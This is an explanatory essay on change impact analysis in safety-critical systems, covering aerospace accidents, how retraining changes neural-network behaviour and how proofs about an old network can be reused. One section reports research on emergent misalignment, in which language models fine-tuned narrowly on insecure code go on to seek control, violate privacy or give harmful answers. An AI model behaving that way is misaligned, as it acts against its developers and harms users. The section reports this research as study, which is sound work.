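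The team first replayed 12 years of problem reports from a process automation company and compared the tool's suggestions with what the engineers had recorded. The top ten suggestions contained about 40 per cent of the affected items. Two development teams on different continents then used the tool in their daily work, and in interviews they said it was valuable.

A list that contains two documents out of five is a useful reminder, but no one could base a safety case on it. The 40 per cent also measures only agreement with earlier engineers. If an engineer overlooked a document years ago, the trial counted the tool as wrong for suggesting it and right for leaving it out. So neither the survey nor the trial shows how many affected items people miss.

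Tools that select tests from code do much better, as the NameRTS trial showed, because a computer can record which code each test runs. It can't record in the same way which code a hazard analysis or a pilot's manual depends on, and the accidents below involve gaps of that kind.

### Ariane 501: unchanged software in a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to the European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996). The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system and its software came from Ariane 4, on which it had flown 57 successful launches, Furniss reported for FlightGlobal, an aviation news service.

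One function in this software aligned the unit's sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart the countdown after a late halt. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the developers kept the function unchanged so that both rockets would use the same software.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) found that the function calculated a value that grows with the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Horizontal speed builds up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4, so the value became too large. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data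 as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The developers had considered this kind of failure. They had found seven conversions at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit processor load, believing that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the speed-related value on Ariane 4, but nobody rechecked it for Ariane 5 because the unit's specification omitted the new rocket's trajectory. BTW Media, a technology news site, also singles out this omission in its summary of the inquiry.

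The analysis failed to identify the change. Comparing the old and new code would have revealed no difference, because the change was in the trajectory. The specification omitted the trajectory, so engineers had no reason to trace its effects to the conversion. The final step, testing, could still have caught the fault, but the tests of the complete flight-control system used simulated outputs in place of the real units. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* records the board's recommendation that future tests include as much real equipment as feasible and feed it realistic data.

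### The 737 MAX: a function that outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing's engineers deliberately changed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the 737 MAX's flight-control computer that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal tail without any command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where the nose tended to rise when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. The extension raised the limit on MCAS's tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

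A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. MCAS activated on both flights and contributed to an extreme nose-down setting of the tail. The Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on the first crash (KNKT, 2019) states that the higher limit caused "a much greater movement of the stabilizer" than Boeing's original safety assessment had specified (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, 2019).

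The size of this movement affects how dangerous a fault would be. Boeing's hazard assessment rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", the category below hazardous. According to the Indonesian conclusions, as reproduced by the aviation site AirInsight, this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Because the rating determines how rigorously the whole function is analysed, an outdated rating can do more damage than a missing link to a single test.

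The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. Their findings, in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), show that the analysis stopped at several points:

- Boeing did not consistently update the hazard assessment and the system safety assessment as MCAS grew.
- The certification plans, and the preliminary safety assessment, did not describe the extension to low speeds.
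- Nobody identified the extra workload that the redesigned function could give the pilots.
- During certification, the description of MCAS came out of the draft operating manual, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

Boeing had identified the change but failed to trace it to all the documents and people it affected.

The FAA's review did not make up for this, because the agency received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and too late to influence the design. Many of the certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. This is a weakness of incremental recertification, because documents that record only differences can make a new function hard to see.

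The FAA had also delegated much of the work to Boeing's own certification organisation. That organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. JATR believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. As the comparison of the three industries showed, an authority can overrule a company's judgement of a change, but it has to know enough about the change to disagree.

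### The A320 software replacement

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database. BEA, the French investigation agency, adds in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The French investigators thought the drop probably occurred as control switched between two of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move surfaces on the tail and wings.

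EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), issued on 28 November, required airlines to replace or modify ELACs running software version L104 on the aircraft concerned, and to install version L103+. They had to do this before the next flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November, but could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

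Airbus and the authorities have described the cause differently. Airbus (2025) mentioned solar radiation in its public statement, while EASA's directive did not. The table also includes EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, and the notice EASA published about it.

| Source | What it gives as the cause |
|---|---|
| Airbus, November 2025 | Intense solar radiation "may corrupt data" that the flight controls need |
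| EASA, emergency directive, November 2025 | A malfunction of the affected ELAC, as a possible contributing factor |
| NTSB text in NTSB Reports | A concern with the ELAC's software design, as a possible contributing factor |
| EASA, replacement directive, July 2026 | Same wording as the emergency directive |
| EASA, notice on the replacement directive | A "susceptibility introduced by a software update" |

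The last entry comes closest to a statement that a change caused the problem. Airbus's alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, described a vulnerability in one type of ELAC hardware when fitted with L104 and exposed to solar flares. The problem may therefore lie in a combination of hardware and software. EASA's directives also required the replacement only on certain aircraft configurations.

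None of these documents explains what L104 changed, how Airbus analysed the change, or which step failed, and the NTSB text describes its investigation as still under way. Several explanations would fit. Engineers may have altered something without noticing that the protection of stored data depended on it. They may have seen the effect but relied on tests that never corrupted the data. The protection may also never have been a written requirement, in which case no trace link would have led to it. Until the investigators publish more, it would be wrong to blame either the method or Airbus's application of it.

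### Was the method at fault, or its use?

The Ariane accident was a failure to apply change impact analysis. Avionics rules treat a move to a new aircraft as a change. The space programme was not bound by those rules, but its engineers could likewise have asked which earlier results depended on the old trajectory. They also had an incentive not to look. Software with a good record is valuable to a developer partly because nobody has to touch it, which makes it tempting to treat the record as proof that the software is safe for the new use.

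The 737 MAX involved both kinds of failure. Boeing had chosen to follow the development guideline ARP4754A, the predecessor of ARP4754B, but JATR found areas where Boeing's processes needed to meet the guideline's aims more robustly. Some assessments no longer matched the design, which is a failure of application. JATR also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed-product rule, but that the rule itself was inadequate. It worked for separate, well-defined changes but did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes, the way systems work together, or the people who operate them.

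The Boeing 737 MAX was the fourth generation of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967, and its certification basis combined regulations dating from 1967 up to Boeing's application. At each generation, Boeing had to examine only the parts that changed and the areas they affected. The analysis can be correct at every step and still leave nobody responsible for the aircraft as a whole. The European railway rules on cumulative effects address this problem more directly.

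Both accidents also involved an assumption that no longer held. The Ariane developers believed that the speed-related value would stay small. Boeing relied on an assumption in FAA guidance that pilots would react immediately to heavy control forces by adjusting the tail or changing the flight conditions, but neither accident crew did so. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, point out that a change of context may invalidate an assumption, and that this effect may not be obvious. Their proposed method automatically highlights some of the effects of a change on the safety case. It could help with a written assumption, such as Boeing's about pilots, but it could not flag one that nobody wrote down.

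### The case for incremental approval

Complete re-verification with the existing tests would not have exposed the problems behind these accidents. Repeating every Ariane 4 test would have produced the same passes, since the inputs described an Ariane 4 flight. Only a new test with the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault. For the MAX, repeating the MCAS tests could have confirmed that the system moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, as designed, but would not have shown how a crew reacts when MCAS moves the tail by mistake and several alarms sound at once. Retesting everything protects against dependencies between known parts that the impact analysis missed, but it doesn't test an assumption that no existing test covers.

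Incremental approval also makes corrections quick, as the A320 case shows. About 6,000 jets were potentially affected (Kammel and Philip 2025, Bloomberg). The software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took at most a few hours between flights, the airline-data company ch-aviation reported, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. Fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting when FLYING published *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Airlines could return to the earlier version, L103+, so quickly because it was already an approved baseline. If every release needed complete recertification, developers would have a strong reason to save up corrections for a few large releases.

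Cost figures for re-verification are hard to find. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts the labour for the A320 replacement at three hours, or $255 per aircraft, and $140,250 for the roughly 550 American aircraft concerned. These figures exclude parts and whatever Airbus spent on analysis and testing. Furniss reported that the measures after the Ariane failure could cost up to $320 million and would delay the next flight well into 1997. That sum covers much more than the test that would have found the fault, but it suggests that a developer can afford a great deal of analysis if it prevents one such failure.

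The overall safety record also supports the practice, though only indirectly. When JATR reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Much of that flying relied on software and equipment that authorities had approved in pieces. But trained crews, backup systems and maintenance also keep flights safe, and they may prevent accidents that errors in the analysis would otherwise cause, so the accident rate doesn't measure how many such errors there are.

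JATR asked authorities to revise the rule for incremental approval rather than abandon it. Developers would evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crew, with effort proportional to the change's impact at that level. This would address problems that individually acceptable changes cause together, but it is partly circular, because developers must know a change's impact before deciding how much effort to spend finding it. For example, raising a limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees looks like a small adjustment to someone who sees only the number.

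## What does a change of weights do to a neural network's behaviour?

Changing a neural network's weights can alter its output for almost every input, often only slightly, and nobody can tell from the weights alone which answers will become wrong. When Boeing raised the limit on MCAS's tail movement, engineers could at least have traced the change to the hazard assessment and the pilots' manual. After retraining, a developer has a new set of weights, none of which can be traced to a particular document in this way.

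### The trace chain of a trained component

A trained component does have a trace chain, and most of it would look familiar to an avionics engineer. Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, have worked one out for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, which no on-board sensor measures. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, describe these links:

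- The performance requirement limits the average error to 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, measured on test data that played no part in training. For a helicopter with a 10,000-kilogram limit, that is 300 kilograms.
- The data requirements cover the 14 flight parameters that the network reads, such as speed, altitude and engine power. Each has a permitted range, and ordinary code scales it to a value between 0 and 1.
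- The datasets come from flights of Airbus helicopters in service.
- The training run produces a model description, which consists of the network's structure and its trained weights.
- Engineers write code for the arithmetic and load the weights from a separate file. The installed network must reproduce the trained network's output bit for bit.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a similar order, in which the data take the place of the low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which a programmer would normally write code. The paper adds that a gap remains between the specified requirements and what the network does. This gap arises at the weights. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft aviation standard for machine learning, describes the low-level design that the machine develops as "not directly traceable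 to functional needs".

A trained weight is the sum of its starting value and thousands of small adjustments, each of which depends on the examples in that training step and on all the weights left by the previous step. Suppose the developer of the runway estimator adds 200 images of snow-covered runways and retrains the network. The new images contribute to practically every weight. They also change the contributions of the older images, because each later step starts from different weights. The changes are therefore not confined to a separate group of weights for snow, and the weights that the network uses for dry runways change too.

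Better records help with part of this. EASA expects developers to document how they produced each version of a model, from the raw data through the training runs, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. If a version is faulty, engineers can then trace the data that went into it. But *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that such records give little insight into how individual samples shape the training, so an engineer can know that the snow images were in the dataset without knowing which answers they changed.

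With fixed weights, the helicopter estimator always produces an identical result from identical readings, because it clears its internal memory before each estimate. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes that a neural network breaks the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. It quotes a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The requirement is statistical because it limits the average error. An average error below 300 kilograms is compatible with an error of 900 kilograms at one take-off, and a retrained version can meet the same requirement while making its 900-kilogram error at a different one.

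Engineers disagree on how to treat the weights file. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map weights to functions, and therefore to meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. They propose a workaround only for Level D software, because the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements at that level. They also reject storing the weights as parameter data, because a large network can't meet DO-178C's conditions for such files. Valot and colleagues do store them as parameter data, for software they assume to be Level C, so that retraining doesn't change the records of the code.

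The two positions are compatible in practice. New weights don't alter the code, so a developer can reasonably keep the old code reviews, although the code was the easiest part to verify. But any of the network's estimates may have changed, so the developer can't assume that earlier tests of those estimates still hold.

Selecting tests by the code they run doesn't help here, because every test of a network runs the same code. A tool that treats the weights as data finds no changed code and selects no tests, while one that treats each weight as a line of code selects all of them.

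### A network with two units

A very small network shows what lies between those extremes. Its inputs x1 and x2 range from 0 to 1, and it computes:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
output = 1 × h1 − 2 × h2
```

Suppose that the system raises a warning if the output reaches 1, and that the developer increases the weight on h1 from 1 to 1.05. The output then rises by 0.05 × h1. Here are seven tests before and after the change:

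| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Old output | New output | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither version |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.95 | Neither version |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.525 | Neither version |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.966 | Neither version |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.029 | New version only |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.036 | New version only |
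| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.1 | Both versions |

The output changes for every input except (0, 0). Because the output depends on the weight, a dependency analysis marks all seven tests as affected. The method assumes that dependencies are sparse, which is not true here.

But h1 can't exceed 2, so the output can't move by more than 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The new output is never lower than the old one, so a result can flip only if it was below the threshold and within 0.1 of it. Three of the seven tests had old results between 0.9 and 1, and two of those three flipped. If all inputs are equally likely, the change flips the decision for about 3.4 per cent of them.

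A change of weights can affect every output, but the effect is bounded. A developer who knows the bound can rerun three tests instead of seven without using any trace links. This requires test records that contain the old outputs, because a record that contains only "pass" doesn't show how close the result was to the threshold.

Some weights affect the output for fewer inputs. Because h2 is zero whenever x1 is no larger than x2, changing its weight from −2 to −2.1 leaves the output unchanged for half of all possible inputs. Retraining rarely has such a limited effect, because it changes all the weights at once and an input unaffected by one change will be affected by others.

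The bound also weakens as networks grow. Suppose the last layer has 1,000 weights, each multiplying a value between 0 and 1, and retraining moves each weight by up to 0.05. In the worst case the output could move by 50, so the bound is useless if the threshold is 1. The real movement would usually be much smaller, because some weights rise while others fall, but proving a tighter limit takes formal methods. Later weights can also enlarge changes from earlier layers. In the example, raising h2 by 0.05 lowers the output by 0.1.

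### Newly broken cases

A flipped result may be a correction or a new mistake, and the total number of errors doesn't show how many there are of each. Suppose the old runway estimator is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test images and the retrained one on 80. Retraining may have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 50 and introduced 30 new ones, all of which could be on images of night landings.

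Machine-learning researchers call a newly broken case a negative flip. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure of these, the share of test cases that are newly broken, which is 3 per cent in the example. They compared two copies of a large image classifier that differed only in the random weights from which training started. Both copies were right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but they differed on 10.4 per cent. If those differences are split equally between newly broken and newly fixed cases, replacing one copy with the other breaks about 5.2 per cent of cases and leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

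An update that greatly improves accuracy still breaks some cases. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a much more accurate network, about 3 per cent of the test images were newly broken. To compare updates of different quality, they divide the rate by

(1 − old error rate) × new error rate,

which is the share that would break if the new model's errors fell without any regard to the old model's. For the runway estimator this is 0.9 × 0.08, or 7.2 per cent. The actual 3 per cent is about 42 per cent of that, so the two versions share many of their mistakes, though far from all.

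Newer experiments give similar figures. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a small classifier on 500 kinds of object and then a larger one on those 500 plus 500 more. On images of the original 500 kinds, the error rate fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent. But 6.14 per cent of these images went from right to wrong, which means that about 9.4 per cent went from wrong to right, or roughly three images corrected for every two newly misclassified.

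Ricci and colleagues explain many of these cases by the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The margin plays the same role as the distance to the threshold in the two-unit network. Adding classes shrinks the margins of the old ones, so a small shift can change an answer. They note that even high-confidence answers flip in extreme cases, so a developer can't safely retest only borderline inputs.

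Developers can reduce the number of newly broken cases during training:

- Yan and colleagues penalise the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on cases that the old model got right. When they retrained the same network on the same data, this cut newly broken cases from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent. The error rate hardly changed.
- Ricci and colleagues also protect the margins of the old classes. In their experiment with 500 added classes, newly broken cases fell from 6.14 to 3.49 per cent.

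Neither method eliminates them. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can bring the rate to zero by copying the old model, but then nothing improves.

Ricci and colleagues trained most of their models from scratch because this breaks the most cases. A developer of certified software would more likely continue from existing weights, but *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) still reports a high rate of newly broken cases when developers fine-tune a pretrained model again on the old and new data together. The paper proposes setting the weights between their old and new values.

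Counting wrong answers can also miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that the new model still classifies correctly, but that an attacker can now cause it to misclassify by altering them slightly. Tests on the unaltered inputs would pass before and after the update.

### Single weights with very large effects

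The number of changed weights is a poor guide to the size of the effect. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on LLaMA2-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights. Resetting one particular weight to its initial value raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 5.9 to 83,224, which means that it could no longer produce sensible language. Disturbing the weight at the same position in a neighbouring layer had no effect on the output.

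Other researchers have since named such numbers super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights at positions that earlier work had identified in five language models. Perplexity rose enormously in all five, by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights. In five other models, they chose weights for their large size, and zeroing those had no measurable effect. An engineer therefore can't find the critical weights by size alone.

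The measured damage also depends on the test. In the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose by a factor of about 4,400, but the score on four-choice questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. A model can lose most of its ability to write and still pick the most likely of four fixed answers, so a developer who checked only the multiple-choice score would have seen a moderate decline.

Retraining doesn't normally set a super weight to zero, so these experiments are a poor model of an ordinary update. But they are a good argument against classifying updates as major or minor by how many weights changed or by how much. The FAA excluded line counts as a measure of software changes for a similar reason. Damage this severe is at least easy to detect, since a model that can't form sentences will fail almost any test that requires it to write.

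### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users intend.

An impact analyst who looked at the fine-tuning data would have chosen to rerun the programming tests and probably little else. But the affected but unmodified behaviour was in other subjects, and no recorded dependency connects examples of faulty code with, say, medical advice.

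*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. The kind of misbehaviour depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things directly. The paper's benchmark measures how much eight kinds of behaviour change between the original model and the fine-tuned one, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. Measuring the change is important because the original model, which change impact analysis would call the baseline, may already have misbehaved in some of these ways.

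*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) disputes how robust the effect is. Its experiments also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but the results were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The paper suggests that part of the effect may come from quirks of the datasets and from how researchers evaluate the models. If so, broad misalignment may be less common than the early results implied. This helps developers only a little in deciding what to retest, because if a minor property of the data determines whether behaviour changes across many subjects, they have to know which property it is.

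The spread is uneven, and it may be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the original models' activations (the values of their internal units) while the models read the test questions. They used these to predict how well aligned the answers to individual questions would be after fine-tuning. This is the closest thing so far to an impact analysis for weights, because the predictions use only the old model. A developer could use them to decide which tests to run first. A missing arrow in a complete dependency graph can justify skipping a test, but these predictions can't, because they can be right for most questions and still wrong for an important one.

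Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a fine-tuned model that had learned the narrow task without the broad side effects. They found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and was better aligned outside that task.

### Updates that change less

If full retraining affects everything, a developer might try a smaller update. A popular kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights in place and adds a correction built from a few numbers. In its simplest form, of rank one, the correction to a weight matrix W consists of two lists of numbers, u and v:

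new W = W + u × vᵀ.

The entry in row i and column j changes by u_i × v_j. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the developer trains only 2,000 numbers, but these change all one million entries.

A rank-one update changes the layer's result for an input x by u × (v·x), where v·x is the sum of the products v_j × x_j. The result stays the same only if v·x is zero. With two inputs and v = (1, −1), the update has no effect when x1 = x2, but it changes the result by u when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The update can change the result only along the direction u, but it can do so for nearly every input. This is consistent with evidence on fine-tuning, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which a single rank-one update was enough to produce broad misalignment.

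The same formula shows what editing a single fact would require. Suppose an engineer wants a language model to answer that a company has moved its head office from Paris to Rome. A rank-one edit would need a v for which v·x is large when the question concerns this company and close to zero otherwise. That is difficult if the model stores many facts in the same units. Subramanian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and colleagues on the neurons that encode particular relations, such as the one between a company and its city. Some neurons encode several relations, and switching off those for one relation can affect others. An edit can also be too narrow. If the model now answers "Rome" but still places the head office in France, the engineer has introduced a contradiction.

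A sparse update changes only a few weights and freezes the rest. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether the most important weights are the best ones to train. On OLMo-1B, which started at about 61 per cent on the four-choice questions, they obtained these results:

| What they trained | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only super weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them | About 25 per cent, the level of guessing |
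| 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer | 64 per cent |
| LoRA, with 0.16 per cent as many trained numbers as the model has weights | 67 per cent |

A sparse update can thus improve a model, provided the developer avoids the super weights, but it can still affect many inputs. In the two-unit network, changing one weight changed every output but one. The developer can compare the files to confirm that all the other weights are identical, but this doesn't make any of the old test results valid for the new network.

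Restricting the update to the last layer has the same weakness. Ricci and colleagues trained only the final layer of a pretrained image classifier, first on 50 classes and then on 100. After the second round, the classifier newly misclassified 7.08 per cent of the images from the original classes, and its error rate on those classes rose from 13.28 to 19.44 per cent. Some of this was unavoidable, because 50 extra classes give a classifier more ways to be wrong. Their margin method reduced the new misclassifications to 3.26 per cent.

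### Linking behaviour to components

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, might supply the missing trace links. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the parts of a language model that cause emergent misalignment. The researchers compared aligned with misaligned answers to find a direction in the model's internal values associated with misalignment. They then ranked the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model they fine-tuned.

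After an update, engineers can therefore check whether those heads behave differently and, if they do, test for misalignment more thoroughly. To justify skipping tests, a trace link would have to meet two further conditions. The heads would have to be the only route to the behaviour, because otherwise a change elsewhere could produce it unnoticed. They would also have to do nothing else, because otherwise an edit to them would affect other behaviour. Finding some of the same locations in different models establishes neither condition, and two of the top five locations were not common to all the models.

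### Separately trained modules

Dividing a task among separate networks restores much more locality. Suppose the developer of the runway estimator trains one network for daylight and another for night, and ordinary code chooses between them by the time of day. Retraining the night network leaves every daytime output identical, bit for bit, so the developer can keep all the daytime test results, as with two programs in separate partitions, and repeat only the night tests. The selection code has requirements and trace links like any other software.

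This advantage depends on how the system chooses between the two estimators. If a third network chose based on the image, retraining that network could send some dusk images to the wrong estimator. Images near the boundary would then need retesting even though neither estimator had changed.

Networks that work in sequence depend on one another more closely. Suppose one network finds the edges of the runway in the image and another uses them to calculate the distance from the centre line. If the developer retrains the edge finder, the distance network is affected but unmodified. Its own test results are still valid, because those tests supply fixed edge positions and its weights are the same, but the results for the pair are not. If the developer originally trained the distance network on the edge finder's output, it may have learned to compensate for edges that were always two pixels too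 far left. A more accurate edge finder would then make the combined estimate worse.

In their draft aviation standard, SAE International and EUROCAE define a machine-learning constituent as one or more whole models together with the data processing they need, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance. In the helicopter system, the constituent contains the weight estimator, the scaling of its inputs and a check that the readings lie within the permitted ranges. A separate model outside the constituent detects readings unlike those in the training data. If Airbus retrained the estimator on flights in colder weather, the estimator might handle those flights well while the unmodified detector still rejected their readings.

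Networks with separate weights can also make the same mistakes. Aircraft makers often install two dissimilar components so that one fault can't disable both. Luettig and colleagues ask how developers could do this with neural networks, which can have similar training data, structure, settings and starting weights. If the day and night networks both learned from images of the same few airports, either could fail at an airport with unusual markings. An update that corrected the fault in one network would leave it in the other.

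## Can a proof about the old network be reused for the new one?

A proof about the old network doesn't automatically hold for the new one, but it can greatly reduce the computation needed for a new proof. If the change is small enough, the old proof can even remain valid unchanged. Either result would help a developer who has just retrained a network, because selecting tests by dependency would then mean rerunning all of them.

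### What a verifier proves

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network N, a region φ of possible inputs and a condition ψ on the output, and tries to prove that the output meets the condition, written ψ(N(x)), for every input x in φ. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs. If the condition fails for some of them, a complete verifier finds one, called a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster but may stop without an answer.

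Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, work with three kinds of property:

- Safety rules. The ACAS Xu networks, built for aircraft collision avoidance, read five numbers about an encounter and choose one of five advisories. For certain ranges of those five numbers, the network must never choose "no conflict".
- Robustness. Every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel must get the same label.
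- Fairness. Two people who differ only in gender must get the same prediction of their income.

A test checks one input, so a proof about a whole region of inputs is much stronger evidence for a safety case, but it is much harder to obtain. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that verification is NP-complete for networks like those described so far, so no known method is fast in every case.

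### Branch and bound

Most modern verifiers use branch and bound. The bounding step quickly calculates a limit that the output can't cross, though the limit may be looser than necessary. If the limit is tight enough to prove the property for a piece of the problem, the verifier is done with that piece. Otherwise, the branching step splits the piece in two, and the verifier bounds each half.

The two-unit network from the previous section is small enough to verify by hand. Its output is h1 − 2 × h2, where h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the output must never fall below −1.5.

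A quick bound looks at the two units separately. Since h1 is at least 0 and h2 is at most 1, the output is at least 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, which is not enough. But no real input gives −2, because h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h2 is 0 as well. The verifier therefore has to split the problem. It can cut the range of an input, or it can split on a unit, treating the inputs that switch the unit on separately from those that leave it at zero. This tree uses one split of each kind:

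```
All inputs                        output at least -2     unsettled
|-- x2 is 0.5 or more             output at least -0.5   proved
|-- x2 is below 0.5               output at least -2     unsettled
    |-- x1 below x2 (h2 off)      output at least 0      proved
    |-- x1 not below x2 (h2 on)   output at least -1     proved
```

In the last piece h2 is x1 − x2, so the output is x1 + x2 − 2 × (x1 − x2) = −x1 + 3 × x2, which can't be lower than −1. The three proved pieces, the leaves of the tree, together cover every input, so the proof is complete. The proof took five bounding calculations, one for each line.

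Splitting on every unit would make all the bounds exact, but a network with n units could then need 2ⁿ calculations, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 units. Verifiers instead use a heuristic that scores the possible splits and picks the most promising one. The choice of heuristic greatly affects how fast the verifier runs.

### Starting from the old tree

Now suppose that retraining moves the two output weights from 1 and −2 to 1.05 and −2.1. A verifier that started from scratch would build the same tree and calculate five bounds again. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, describe a tool called IVAN that begins with the old tree instead. It combines three techniques:

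1. Reuse. IVAN skips the pieces that the verifier could not settle last time and bounds only the leaves, using the new weights. In the example, the new bounds are −0.525, 0 and −1.05. All are above −1.5, so three calculations are enough.
2. Pruning. IVAN scores each old split by how much it raised the bound in the half that gained less. The cut of x2 raised the bound to −0.5 in one half but left it at −2 in the other, so it scores 0. The split on h2 raised the bound from −2 to 0 and −1, so it scores 1. IVAN removes low-scoring splits and keeps the branch whose bound was closest to that of the piece above it. Here the cut of x2 disappears and the split on h2 moves to the top, which leaves two leaves to bound.
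3. Reordering. If a leaf fails, IVAN has to split it further. It then chooses splits by a mixture of the usual heuristic and the scores from the old proof, so splits that worked well before get priority.

In the paper's example of a four-unit network, reuse alone reduces the number of calculations from nine to five, and adding pruning reduces it to three.

Reusing the old tree can't make IVAN produce a false proof. Any full set of leaves covers all the inputs, whichever network it came from, and IVAN recalculates every bound with the new weights. If the weight on h2 had moved to −2.6, the leaf with h2 on would have a bound of −1.6. The verifier would run the network on the input that gives this bound, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, get an output of −1.6, and report a counterexample. If the two networks are very different, reusing the old tree only wastes time. A missing trace link in a conventional impact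 analysis is more dangerous, because engineers then skip a test they need.

### How much time the old tree saves

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, and on ACAS Xu networks. They changed the networks by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the network runs on a smaller computer. This is a realistic problem for certification, because a developer may prove a property of the trained network and then install a compressed version that the proof doesn't cover.

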